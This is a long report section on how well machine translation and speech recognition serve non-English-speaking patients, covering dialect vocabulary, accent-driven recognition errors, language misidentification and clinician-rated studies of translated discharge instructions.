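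The word *intoxicado* played a part in a medical disaster in 1980 that involved no machine translation. Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old baseball player, arrived at a South Florida hospital in a coma caused by bleeding in the brain. His mother and his girlfriend's mother blamed a bad hamburger and thought he was *intoxicado*. According to Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which retells the work of the researcher Gail Price-Wise, the mother later told Price-Wise she had said in English that the hamburger "intoxicated" him and that he had taken no alcohol or drugs. Doctors put him in intensive care for a probable drug overdose, and two days passed before one of them noticed signs of a neurological disorder. By then the damage was permanent. The family and the healthcare provider settled for $71 million to pay for round-the-clock care for life.

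The word was not the only cause, because the first physical examination also pointed to an overdose, according to an account quoted on the blog of Canopy, a medical language company. One of the doctors came from Bolivia, but the Cuban sense of the word is unknown there. A Spanish speaker or a tool that supports Spanish can still get a word wrong if its local meaning is unfamiliar to the speaker or missing from the tool.

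*Arresto*, another of KFF Health News's examples, is a different kind of error from *guagua*, whose correct translation depends on who the patient is. *Arresto* means detention by the police, so translating "cardiac arrest" word for word gives the wrong meaning. The usual term is *paro cardíaco*, which a model can learn from any Spanish medical textbook because it is correct regardless of who the patient is.

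### Everyday names for symptoms

Spanish has at least a dozen ways to say that someone has the flu, depending on the country. KFF Health News lists *tener gripe*, *tener gripa*, *engriparse*, *agriparse*, *estar agripado*, *estar griposo*, *agarrar la gripe* and *coger la influenza*. Most do little harm, since nearly all contain a recognisable form of *gripe*. *Coger la influenza* is riskier in a leaflet because *coger* is the ordinary verb for "catch" in Spain but a vulgar word for sex in Mexico.

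More serious errors occur when the everyday word for one symptom looks like the name of another. In Violet's *Case vignette*, an invented example for training clinicians, a man with diabetes tells an emergency department clerk that he has *fatiga*. The clerk understands "fatigue" and asks him to wait. In Caribbean Spanish, *fatiga* often means shortness of breath. Medical writing uses terms such as *disnea* and *dificultad para respirar* instead, so the training data of a model that learned from written medical Spanish contains few examples of *fatiga* in this sense. The model would also translate the word as "fatigue", which would not look odd in a chart.

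The same gap affects instructions about food. When Mayor-Rocher and colleagues asked nine models for the word for beans, none gave *habas* for the Andes, where the study found it was the most common word. For the Caribbean coast of South America, models gave *frijoles* or *alubias*, but people there say *caraotas*. In much of the Spanish-speaking world *habas* are broad beans, so a diet sheet that uses the wrong term could tell a patient to avoid the wrong food.

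### Too formal, or formal by turns

English has one word for "you", but Spanish distinguishes between *tú*, for friends and children, and *usted*, for strangers and elders. In Vietnamese, the right word depends on a person's rank in the family and community. Ching Wong, who has translated health material into Vietnamese for 30 years, told KFF Health News that a doctor who uses the wrong word could give offence. The English text does not show which form is right, so the model's choice may change from one sentence to the next. In one of Alastruey and colleagues' examples, a set of painting instructions switches from *tú* to *usted* in the second sentence. Tools that translate one sentence at a time are probably more prone to this, because they do not take earlier sentences into account.

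Formality can also weaken an instruction. Rithy Lim, a Khmer interpreter in California, recalled a daughter who told her mother that she "should not" eat before surgery, when the instructions were that she could not. The mother ate breakfast, and the hospital had to reschedule the operation. A language model could make the same error if a user asks it for a gentler tone.

Standard Arabic is often the right choice on paper, because people who went to school in Morocco or Iraq can read it and the dialects have no standard spelling. When an AI interpreter reads it aloud, it sounds like a news bulletin, and patients with little schooling may follow only part of it. Spanish-speaking patients can have a similar problem with written text. The Language Interaction Lab's *Better translation won't improve health AI for immigrants* describes a 2026 study that interviewed 14 patient navigators in Illinois,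 who help patients find and use care. The navigators said that many of the Spanish speakers they support cannot read in any language. They also said that many hesitate to correct a provider or ask for clarification, so these patients are unlikely to point out that a word was too formal.

### Two languages in one message

Many patients use more than one language in the same conversation. Lou and colleagues note that Mayan speakers often mix in Spanish, or another Mayan language, where the languages are in close contact. In the United States, they also use English words such as "appointment" and "nurse". Most tools ask the user to choose a single language, and products differ in how they handle words from the others.

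Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested this on eleven live speech recognisers in October and November 2026. They made 100 recordings, each joining an English clip to one in another language, and counted a language as lost if less than a fifth of its words appeared in the transcript. With only English selected, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Deepgram's Nova-3 and a self-hosted copy of OpenAI's Whisper lost the other language in 86 to 99 percent of recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33 to 46 percent. OpenAI's two hosted recognisers and Meta's lost it in at most 20 percent, even with only English selected.

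The differences were as large in 300 recordings that joined two languages other than English. With both languages selected, the self-hosted Whisper lost one of them in 87 percent of recordings and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe in about 4 percent. The test was easier than real conversation in that the switch always came at a sentence boundary after a short pause. The speaker also changed at that point, which does not happen when a single patient switches languages, and the test included no Mayan language. But this type of failure matters for a clinic, because if a patient gives his name and age in English and then describes his chest pain in Spanish, some products will return a clean transcript of his name and age and leave out the chest pain.

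### How accents affect speech recognition

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate. They line up the transcript with a correct one and count the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the extra words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A word error rate of 20 percent means roughly one error for every five words. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the recogniser adds enough words that weren't spoken. All errors have equal weight, so a missing "the" counts as much as a missing "not". In an AI interpreter, these errors carry over into the translation step.

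Error rates differ moderately between native Spanish dialects. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, ran recordings of 278 speakers through YouTube's captions, which have one Spanish setting for every country. The error rate was 16 percent for Puerto Rican women, 18 percent for Mexicans, 20 to 22 percent for Peruvians, Chileans, Colombians and Venezuelans, and 24 percent for Argentines. The comparison is limited because there were only five Puerto Rican speakers, and the Mexican recordings were public talks while the others were mostly read sentences. Loudness predicted errors better than country did, and the country differences were no longer statistically significant once the analysis included loudness. The effect of loudness is a concern for hospitals, where sick people often speak quietly.

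Mansoor and colleagues used 20 short clips for each variety and eleven newer systems, so their results allow a comparison between Spanish and Arabic:

| Variety | Type of speech | Word error rate, best to worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | Read sentences | 2.2–8.7% |
| Puerto Rican Spanish | Read sentences | 3.7–8.9% |
| Spanish of Spain | European Parliament speeches | 7.9–19.5% |
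| Standard Arabic, Egyptian speakers | Read sentences | 2.6–14.3% |
| Saudi Arabic | Dialect speech | 27.7–39.1% |
| Emirati Arabic | Dialect speech | 48.8–61.8% |

The Arabic gap is too large for the small samples to explain. Part of it arises because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than ordinary talk, and part because a correct transcript of a dialect word may be spelled differently from the researchers' version. Changing supplier would not solve the problem, since 21 of the 220 clips in languages other than English had error rates above 30 percent with all eleven systems, and 20 of those 21 were Saudi or Emirati. Where suppliers offered a regional setting such as "Arabic (United Arab Emirates)", choosing it barely changed the transcripts.

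Two larger tests also found high error rates for dialectal Arabic. Ghahroodi and colleagues made 13.7 hours of new recordings of people describing pictures in their own dialect, so that no system could have trained on them. The best recogniser, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had an error rate of 35 percent. Error rates for neighbouring dialects could differ by up to 17 percentage points. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 recognisers and reports a lowest error rate of 10 percent for standard Arabic, 54 percent for Gulf Arabic and 71 to 75 percent for two Iraqi varieties. By contrast, Iraqi speech was among the easiest in Ghahroodi and colleagues' test, at 28 percent. The two tests used different systems and recordings, so a hospital cannot use either to predict how well a tool will work with its own Iraqi patients.

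None of these Spanish or Arabic tests used medical conversations, and the evidence on medical speech comes mainly from English. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) used recordings of patients talking with nurses during home visits. One of Amazon's transcription services had a median error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for White patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Both rates are far above those for people reading sentences in a quiet room, though race is only a rough stand-in for dialect. In *Afrispeech-Dialog*, Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 simulated conversations in African-accented English, some of them medical, and found that speech recognisers did more than 10 percent worse on them than on native accents.

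*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), a test on medical speech, also found much higher error rates for Nigerian-accented English. Surprisingly, recognisers did better on medical terms than on other words. The researchers warn that this should not reassure readers, because the score counts "ampicillin" in place of "amoxicillin" as one ordinary error, although doctors do not use the two antibiotics for all the same infections.

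Nobody appears to have measured how well speech recognisers handle Spanish spoken by people whose first language is a Mayan language. These speakers carry sounds from their first language into Spanish. Q'anjob'al, for instance, has no "f", so *fiebre* (fever) may sound closer to *piebre*. The closest study, *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), covers learners in online Spanish classes, whose speech is a poor guide to that of a farm worker who learned Spanish at the market. Recognisers probably make more errors with Mayan-language speakers than with speakers of any of the native dialects in the table, but how many more is unknown.

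### When software picks the wrong language

Some tools detect the language automatically, using a few seconds of speech to pick the most likely language from a fixed list. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, show that a widely used detector, trained on 6,600 hours of YouTube speech, often picks the speaker's first language instead of the language spoken. On two collections of recordings, it recognised English correctly in 88 and 73 percent of cases for mainstream British and North American accents, and in fewer than 60 percent for foreign ones. When it misidentified Dutch-accented English, it labelled the speech Dutch 83 percent of the time. French and German showed the same pattern, with accuracy for German falling from 93 to 61 percent.

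To find out why, Bafna and Wiesner cut recordings into half-second pieces and reversed the order of the pieces. This made the speech impossible to follow, but the detector's accuracy fell by less than two percent. The detector must therefore rely mostly on individual sounds rather than words, and accents change those sounds. When the researchers also gave the detector a phonetic transcript, its accuracy on one collection of foreign-accented English rose from 57 to 82 percent.

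Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, found the same fault in detectors from Meta. The largest, which covers 4,017 languages, labelled accented English as English in 14, 57 and 93 percent of clips in three collections. The lowest figure was for speakers from India, who had the strongest accents. It sometimes labelled Spanish-accented English as Catalan. Their remedy uses the detector's own list of numbers, x. They compare native English with native speech in other languages to find the direction û along which the two differ, and then remove that component:

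x′ = x − (û · x) û

This raised recognition of Indian-accented English by 51 to 71 percentage points, with almost no effect on recognition of native speech. Both remedies come from research studies, and a hospital cannot tell from a sales sheet whether its product includes either.

The wrong label can also put text in the wrong script. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are close, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Mansoor and colleagues found that three of eleven recognisers wrote most Urdu clips in Devanagari, one of them even with Urdu selected. Many Urdu speakers cannot read Devanagari, so they could not check the transcript.

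The same mechanism could lead a language detector to give almost any label to a Q'anjob'al speaker's Spanish, though no test has covered this case. If he speaks Q'anjob'al and the detector's list does not include it, the detector will still choose a language from the list unless its designers added an "unknown" option. A clerk who writes "Spanish" on his chart can at least ask him again which language he speaks.

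### Medical studies seldom name a dialect

Studies that score medical translation into or out of a named dialect are hard to find. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) compares 16 language models on 16 Arabic dialects, but it uses general sentences rather than medical ones. Medical studies mostly treat each language as uniform, under a broad label such as "Spanish" or "Arabic". Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found at least 90 percent of sentences accurate when ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated discharge instructions into Spanish. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* ranks three chatbots on their translations into Arabic.

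An average like this can hide a bad result for a minority. Suppose a tool translates 95 percent of sentences correctly for the four-fifths of a clinic's patients who speak something close to the standard, and 70 percent for the rest. The overall figure is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. Raters can also miss dialect errors, because a professional who knows the vocabulary of several countries may accept a word that a patient has never heard.

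*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* is a small study of Claude Sonnet whose reviewers included interpreters. The reviewers flagged only one translation, which involved a regional difference in vocabulary. The researchers suggest that future prompts could include the patient's nationality or dialect. This might help a Cuban or Chilean patient, but if a Guatemalan patient's first language is Mam, giving only their nationality would lead the model to write better Guatemalan Spanish instead of Mam.

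## Written instructions judged by bilingual readers

Most evidence on the safety of machine translation in hospitals comes from bilingual readers who compare the output with the English original. They usually judge discharge instructions, which tell patients what medicines to take at home, which symptoms they should return for and when to see a doctor again. In tests published since 2019, machine translation has come close to professional translation in Spanish but fallen well short of it in Haitian Creole, Somali and several other languages.

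### How raters score a translation

In the most complete version of the test, software and a professional translator each translate the same instructions. Raters read each translation beside the English without knowing which of the two produced it, and score it from 1 to 5 on four scales. Fluency covers grammar, vocabulary and flow. Adequacy is how much of the information the translation conveys, and meaning is whether it conveys the right sense. Severity is how the errors could affect the patient.

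In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) score the severity of errors from 5 to 1. A 5 has no effect on care, a 4 has an unclear effect, a 3 delays care, a 2 impairs care and a 1 harms the patient. They count any score of 3 or less as a clinically significant error, as do several other studies. Counting these errors is more informative than averaging the scores. If nine passages score 5 and one scores 1, the average is a high 4.6, but one passage in ten could harm a patient.

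The length of the passage also matters. If a share p of sentences contains a serious error, and errors fall independently, the chance that a text of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Some studies report errors per sentence and others per passage or per instruction, so their percentages are not directly comparable. If 5 percent of sentences contain an error, a four-sentence passage has a 19 percent chance of containing at least one, and a ten-sentence instruction has a 40 percent chance.

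Another method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has raters mark each error by type and label it minor, major or critical. Both methods take so much time that *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* recommends hospitals use them only periodically, on a sample of translations.

### Google Translate in the emergency department

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested Google Translate after it switched to translating whole sentences. They used it to translate 100 instructions that emergency staff had typed freely, 647 sentences in all, into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators turned the output back into English (back-translation), and two clinicians compared the result with the original. A third clinician settled disagreements.

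The clinicians judged 92 percent of the Spanish sentences and 81 percent of the Chinese ones accurate. They saw potential for clinically significant harm in 15 Spanish sentences (2 percent) and 50 Chinese sentences (8 percent). Because there were 100 instructions, up to half of the Chinese versions could have contained such a sentence. Potential for harm was more common in sentences about medication, at 6 percent in Spanish and 16 percent in Chinese.

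One instruction told the patient to "hold" a kidney medicine until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In hospital English, "hold" means to stop taking it. The Spanish translation said to keep the medicine and the Chinese said to keep taking it, and the clinicians rated both errors life-threatening. Models have trouble with words like "hold" because the ordinary sense is far more common in their training text than the clinical one.

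Many other errors originated in the English text. A clinician had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and the software translated "stain" literally, as a spot on the back. The abbreviation "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. Sentences with spelling or grammar errors had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages. English readers correct such errors without noticing, but patients who see only the translation can't. In the university's account of the study, Kurtzman adds that "skip a meal" was translated into Chinese as "jump over" a meal.

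Khoong and colleagues cautiously supported using the software, provided that patients also got the English text and a warning about possible errors. They tested only two languages, both with a great deal of digital text, and had no professional translations for comparison.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues widened the range to seven languages common in Los Angeles. Between March 2019 and February 2020 they recruited 20 bilingual volunteers who were neither health care workers nor linguists. Each read 20 common discharge phrases in Google's translation and explained in English what they meant. A doctor or nurse practitioner then rated the severity of any misunderstanding.

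The translations preserved the meaning in 94 percent of cases in Spanish, 90 percent in Tagalog, about 82 percent in Korean and Chinese, 78 percent in Vietnamese, 68 percent in Farsi and 55 percent in Armenian. The Spanish and Chinese figures are close to those of Khoong and colleagues, although the two studies used quite different raters. The Armenian figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of 38 to 71 percent, because it comes from 40 judgements by two volunteers.

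An Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction that patients could take it as needed for pain. That error is absurd enough for a patient to question, but one in Chinese was more dangerous. The original said that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should take no more of it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The translation replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean", so a patient who followed it would avoid soybeans and might keep taking the drug.

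The volunteers had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years and spoke English well. They could probably guess the English idiom behind an odd phrase, which a recent immigrant could not. Taira and colleagues say their figures may therefore be too high.

### ChatGPT and Haitian Creole

In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, Rao, McGee and Seideman used ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Translate to translate two paediatric urology handouts in May 2023. One professional translator per language marked the errors. In Spanish, ChatGPT mistranslated 4 percent of the 132 sentences and Google 18 percent. In Vietnamese, ChatGPT mistranslated 24 percent and Google 11 percent. Both did badly in Russian, with 36 percent for ChatGPT and 42 percent for Google.

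Unlike Google, ChatGPT also replaced the last paragraph of the circumcision handout with invented text, in both Vietnamese and Russian. The Russian version lost the list of warning signs after surgery, such as fever, bleeding and pus.

A 2024 study by Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on 20 standardised paediatric discharge instructions, translated into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools scored about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, according to Medical Xpress (2024), raters found potentially clinically significant errors in 33.3 percent of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3 percent of Google's and 8.3 percent of the professionals'.

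The American Academy of Pediatrics, which published the study in its journal, attributes the difference to the smaller amount of digital text in Haitian Creole. The instructions were standardised, so the test probably overstated the software's accuracy. Haitian Creole translations score higher when software rates them, as in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026).

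Raters liked the professional translation best in 48 percent of cases in Haitian Creole, 43 percent in Portuguese and 15 percent in Spanish. The Portuguese result shows that a translation can be about as safe as a professional's and still read less well.

### Real instructions in Seattle

Martos and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, using 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The instructions covered a range of diagnoses and had a median length of 243 words. Doctors wrote six sets freely, built 27 from stock phrases, and combined the two methods in one. The sample is therefore closer to real practice than a standard leaflet, but it contains few of the typing errors that caused problems in Khoong and colleagues' study.

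The hospital's staff first compared two Microsoft products on two instructions per language. They chose Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model, over a large language model, partly because they feared that the language model would invent content. They then trained Azure further on the hospital's own professionally translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali. Bilingual staff compared the results without knowing which version was which, and found that the extra training helped only in Vietnamese. The hospital therefore used the adapted model for Vietnamese and the standard one for Spanish, Chinese and Somali.

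The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators who had not worked on the translations practised together on six instructions, then each scored about half of the sections. The same person always scored the machine and professional versions of an instruction, but not consecutively. If a translator could not judge the clinical effect of an error, two paediatricians decided.

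The table gives the share of sections, and of whole instructions, with at least one clinically significant error.

| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

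One instruction told parents to check before each feed that the nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, was in the right place. The machine translated the tube's name as "test tube". Raters gave this error the worst score, 1, because a misplaced feeding tube can let liquid food into the lungs. Another instruction warned of changes in sensation after surgery, which the machine translated as "changes in poetry". That error scored 2, for impaired care, because parents would not learn to expect numbness.

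Only one of the 34 machine-translated Somali instructions was free of clinically significant errors. The machine translations scored an average of 2.31 for meaning, compared with 4.28 for the professional translations.

The results for Spanish were nearly tied. Before the study, Martos and colleagues had agreed with the hospital's language staff that a gap of less than 0.2 points would be too small to matter, so the machine would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lay below 0.2. It passed on adequacy, where the gap was 0.08 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.19. It narrowly failed on meaning, where the gap was also 0.08 but the interval reached 0.20. It passed easily on severity and was clearly worse on fluency, scoring 3.82 against 4.20.

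The machine and professional Spanish translations each had errors in ten sections, but the machine's errors were in eight instructions and the professionals' in four. The difference is not statistically significant with so few instructions. If it held in a larger sample, twice as many families would go home with a faulty page, despite the same error rate per section.

### Professional translators make errors too

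The professional translations came from a commercial vendor of the kind hospitals normally use. Between 7 and 20 percent of their sections contained a clinically significant error, and 20 of the 34 Chinese instructions had at least one. In Brewster and colleagues' study, the rate for professional translations into Haitian Creole was 8.3 percent.

These figures probably overstate the danger. A score of 3 covers any error that could delay care, and an instruction of several hundred words has many places for one. Translators also disagree about the best wording, so a strict rater will mark errors that another would accept. The same raters found faults in 88 percent of the software's Chinese instructions and 59 percent of the professionals', so without the professional comparison a reader might blame the software for too much.

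In Spanish, the best recent models match professionals on this measure. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 20 real paediatric instructions in August 2024. Three professional medical translators scored these and human translations using the MQM method. The scores differed by 1.6 points on a scale of 100, within the five-point limit the researchers had set for equivalence. The raters preferred the machine's version 52 percent of the time.

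In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, two doctors and two certified interpreters rated Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations of 100 real instructions, giving average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 on every scale. The only objection was to a regional word choice, *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", which one reviewer questioned. The study did not compare the translations with professional ones, and the researchers had refined their prompt on instructions from the same hospital, so the results might not be as good at another hospital.

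### Why Chinese did badly

Martos and colleagues point to the differences between the two languages as an explanation for the 52 percent error rate for Chinese, since translation software is known to do worse when sentence structure differs greatly. A shortage of training data cannot explain the rate, because Chinese has an enormous amount of digital text.

An example from Khoong and colleagues shows how this can happen. The English instructions told patients to see their own doctor tomorrow for a medicine refill, and to seek immediate care if they became confused or had severe abdominal pain. Spanish can keep that order, and the Spanish translation was accurate. Chinese normally puts the "if" part first, and the Chinese translation moved it to the front of the whole sentence, where it applied to both instructions. Patients with confusion or severe pain were therefore told to see their family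 doctor for a refill tomorrow and also to seek treatment immediately. The translation kept all the information but muddled the urgent advice. The Seattle scores fit this pattern, with the machine's Chinese scoring 4.23 for adequacy but only 3.31 for meaning.

The choice of software also matters. In the test by Kong and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90 percent of sentences right in Chinese, as they had in Spanish. An earlier poster from the same project, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, reports 94.6 percent for OpenAI's model in Chinese and 89.5 percent for Google, on 50 real instructions. A model that processes the whole instruction before translating has a better chance of placing an "if" correctly. The hospital in Seattle had rejected a large language model as the riskier choice, which may have been a mistake for Chinese. However, Dzuali, Seiger and colleagues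 (2024), in *ChatGPT May Improve Access to Language-Concordant Care*, tested ChatGPT on patient education material and found its Mandarin weaker than its Spanish and Russian.

Strict raters could account for part of the result. The professional translations scored worst in Chinese too, which suggests the two Chinese raters were stricter than the others or the vendor's Chinese translators were weaker. Martos and colleagues warn against comparing languages for this reason. But strictness cannot account for the gap between machine and professional translations, because the same people scored both. The gap was 32 percentage points in Chinese, 27 in Vietnamese and 79 in Somali.

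Some of the difference between Khoong and colleagues' 8 percent and the 52 percent in Seattle also arises because the first figure counts sentences and the second counts sections. If a section holds about four sentences, an 8 percent rate per sentence would put a serious error in about 28 percent of sections. The rest of the difference must come from the software, the texts and the raters.

### Russian, Albanian and Vietnamese

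Results for Russian are also mixed, even though plenty of text exists in the language. Kong and colleagues found both tools weaker in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* reports their figures as about 89 percent of sentences accurate for GPT-4 and 80 percent for Google, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6 percent of instruction sets. Rao and colleagues' Russian translator found errors in more than a third of sentences, while Dzuali and colleagues thought ChatGPT's Russian promising. The three studies used different texts, versions and raters, and it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the Russian and how much from the raters.

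Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Averaged over the four scales and three languages, ChatGPT-4 scored 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google 3.19.

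The translators who rated the texts found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's output. They found such errors by both Copilot and Google in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones. In the Albanian instruction about bleeding in pregnancy, Google translated "dates" as "appointments". None of the Vietnamese translations seemed harmful to the rater.

The absence of harmful errors is weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, of four short instructions into three languages. Even if 22 percent of its translations were harmful, it would produce 12 without a harmful error about one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues also had only one rater per language and no professional translations. The raters described mistakes that another rater might have marked more severely. In Albanian, ChatGPT-4 left out the word "fetal" from "fetal heart rate",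 and all three tools gave an inaccurate diagnosis in the chest pain instruction.

Raters can also disagree with the hospital about what a good translation is. The Portuguese and Albanian raters wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could recognise them at an American pharmacy. They gave the tools lower marks for translating the names, although a translator in Brazil would also translate them.

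### Two warnings from 2026

Clinicians find serious errors even in Spanish translations. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study of large language models. Clinicians reviewing the Spanish output found mistranslated medication instructions, missing warnings about when to return, and errors in negation and urgency. Automatic scores had missed many of these errors. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, gives the example of "take with food" turning into its opposite. Longer prompts describing the patient and clinical setting improved readability. The account names no models and gives no error rates, so it is evidence that such errors occur but not of how often.

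The emergency physician Jue (2026) tried a harder test with the interpreter services department at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. Translators received phrases that ChatGPT or Google Translate had put into other languages and had to translate them back into English without seeing the original. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, both tools had produced nonsense phrases and made-up words. The test was small, and Jue gives neither figures nor software versions. But the translators, like patients, had only the translation to go on. A rater who can see the English already knows what a garbled sentence is supposed to mean, and may find it clearer than it is.

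### Languages and models without a test

No study appears to have had people rate patient instructions translated by a model released in 2026. The newest versions named in the studies above, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, date from 2024. Newer models may well do better, particularly in languages such as Chinese and Vietnamese, where training text exists. A hospital buying a current product can't cite these studies as proof that it is safe or unsafe.

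There also appears to be no human-rated test of medical translation in any Indigenous language of the Americas, including Q'anjob'al, Mam, Quechua and Navajo. Research on these languages uses general text. For example, *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) improved Quechua translation by standardizing the spelling, but its fixed rules may not work for other varieties of Quechua. Somali, the closest case with good data, has far more written text than Q'anjob'al, and its 92 percent error rate gives no reason to expect a usable discharge letter in Q'anjob'al.

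A recent result is more hopeful for low-resource languages. In *Labadain-MedQA*, De Jesus and Nunes (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate medical questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated 100 short texts without knowing which were machine translations. The machine translations averaged 4.18 for medical accuracy and 3.86 for fluency, compared with 4.53 and 4.33 for a professional translator's work.

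That is a much smaller gap than the Somali one in Seattle, probably in part because of the method. The researchers gave the model ten sample translations, had it correct its own spelling in a second pass, and refined both prompts after reading the output. Half of the texts came from flashcards for medical students, which consist of short factual sentences full of international terms such as *estradiól*, whereas a discharge instruction has to say what to do, when, and under what conditions. The study reports average scores but no count of dangerous errors, so it is hard to compare with the Somali result. Still, it suggests that a newer model, set up carefully, can be useful in a language with little text.

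### Few raters, who often disagree

Few people can rate a medical translation, especially in the languages where the rating matters most. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, could have clinicians check only some samples in some languages because they had so little time. Wu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues had one rater per language. Martos and colleagues had two, but only one rated each section after the practice round.

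A study with only one rater can't separate the quality of a translation from the rater's taste. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the many critical errors in their Russian texts could reflect one person's interpretation. De Jesus and Nunes used two raters, who agreed less about the medical accuracy of the machine translations (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about that of the professional translations (0.86).

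Raters may also guess which version the machine wrote. Martos and colleagues acknowledge that odd phrasing could have revealed it. Rao and colleagues labelled ChatGPT "Engine 1" on every document, so a translator who disliked its first sample could have judged its later translations more strictly.

Most raters are professionals, and patients may judge translations differently. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025), which tested corrected machine drafts in six languages, is unusual in including family caregivers among the raters.

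### Ratings are not patient outcomes

None of these studies followed patients home to see whether they took the right dose or came back in time. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong says that no studies have yet shown that machine translation affects the quality of care. She also questions the usual comparison with professional translation, which is often unavailable. One study found that only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English got discharge instructions in that language, so for most of these patients the alternative to machine translation is instructions in English.

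Khoong concludes that hospitals could consider unreviewed machine translation for low-risk messages from English to Spanish, though US rules require human review for critical text. Her argument is strongest where errors are rare. A Somali parent given a page in English knows she hasn't understood it and may ask someone, but if she is given a Somali translation with a serious error in almost every section, she may think she has understood it.

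The closest evidence to a patient outcome comes from a randomised study in London. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, gave a booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer, to 121 healthy adults who preferred to get medical information in Bengali or Sylheti. Sylheti speakers mostly read Bengali, so some participants were reading a variety they do not speak. About half got a Google translation and the rest a professional one. An independent assessment found 11 errors in the Google translation that changed the meaning completely or made the text unusable, and one in the professional translation. One of these errors turned a statement that the medicine would kill myeloma cells into an instruction to the patient to kill them.

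The participants then answered questions about the booklet. The main measure was whether they understood that the treatment could extend life but not cure the disease. Only 16.4 percent of those given the machine translation and 15 percent of those given the professional one understood this.

The result does not show that the 11 errors were harmless. Hardly anyone understood either version, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference, and the confidence interval for the odds of understanding the machine translation runs from a third of the odds for the professional translation to three times those odds. One of the two key questions asked whether it was true or false that the medicines could cure the disease completely. Only 39 percent of the machine translation's readers and 48 percent of the professional translation's readers answered correctly, while guessing would have given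 about 50 percent. The booklet was written in simple English for patients, but it failed to convey its main point in either translation.

In the second part of the study, 91 of the participants had a simulated consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Sixty percent of those who also got a consent form in both Bengali and English understood the aim of treatment, compared with 35 percent of those who got the form only in English. A good translation seems to help most when patients can also hear the information and ask questions about it.

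### Only from English

All of these tests cover translation from English into the patient's language. Patients also write to their clinics, mostly through online portals, and staff may use the same software to read the messages. Software usually scores higher when translating into English than out of it, but patients' messages contain the typing errors, regional words and missing context that cause mistranslations. A nurse who doesn't read the patient's language could not check the English version, just as a patient who doesn't read English cannot check a translated discharge letter.

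## Automatic scores, and why they show a smaller gap

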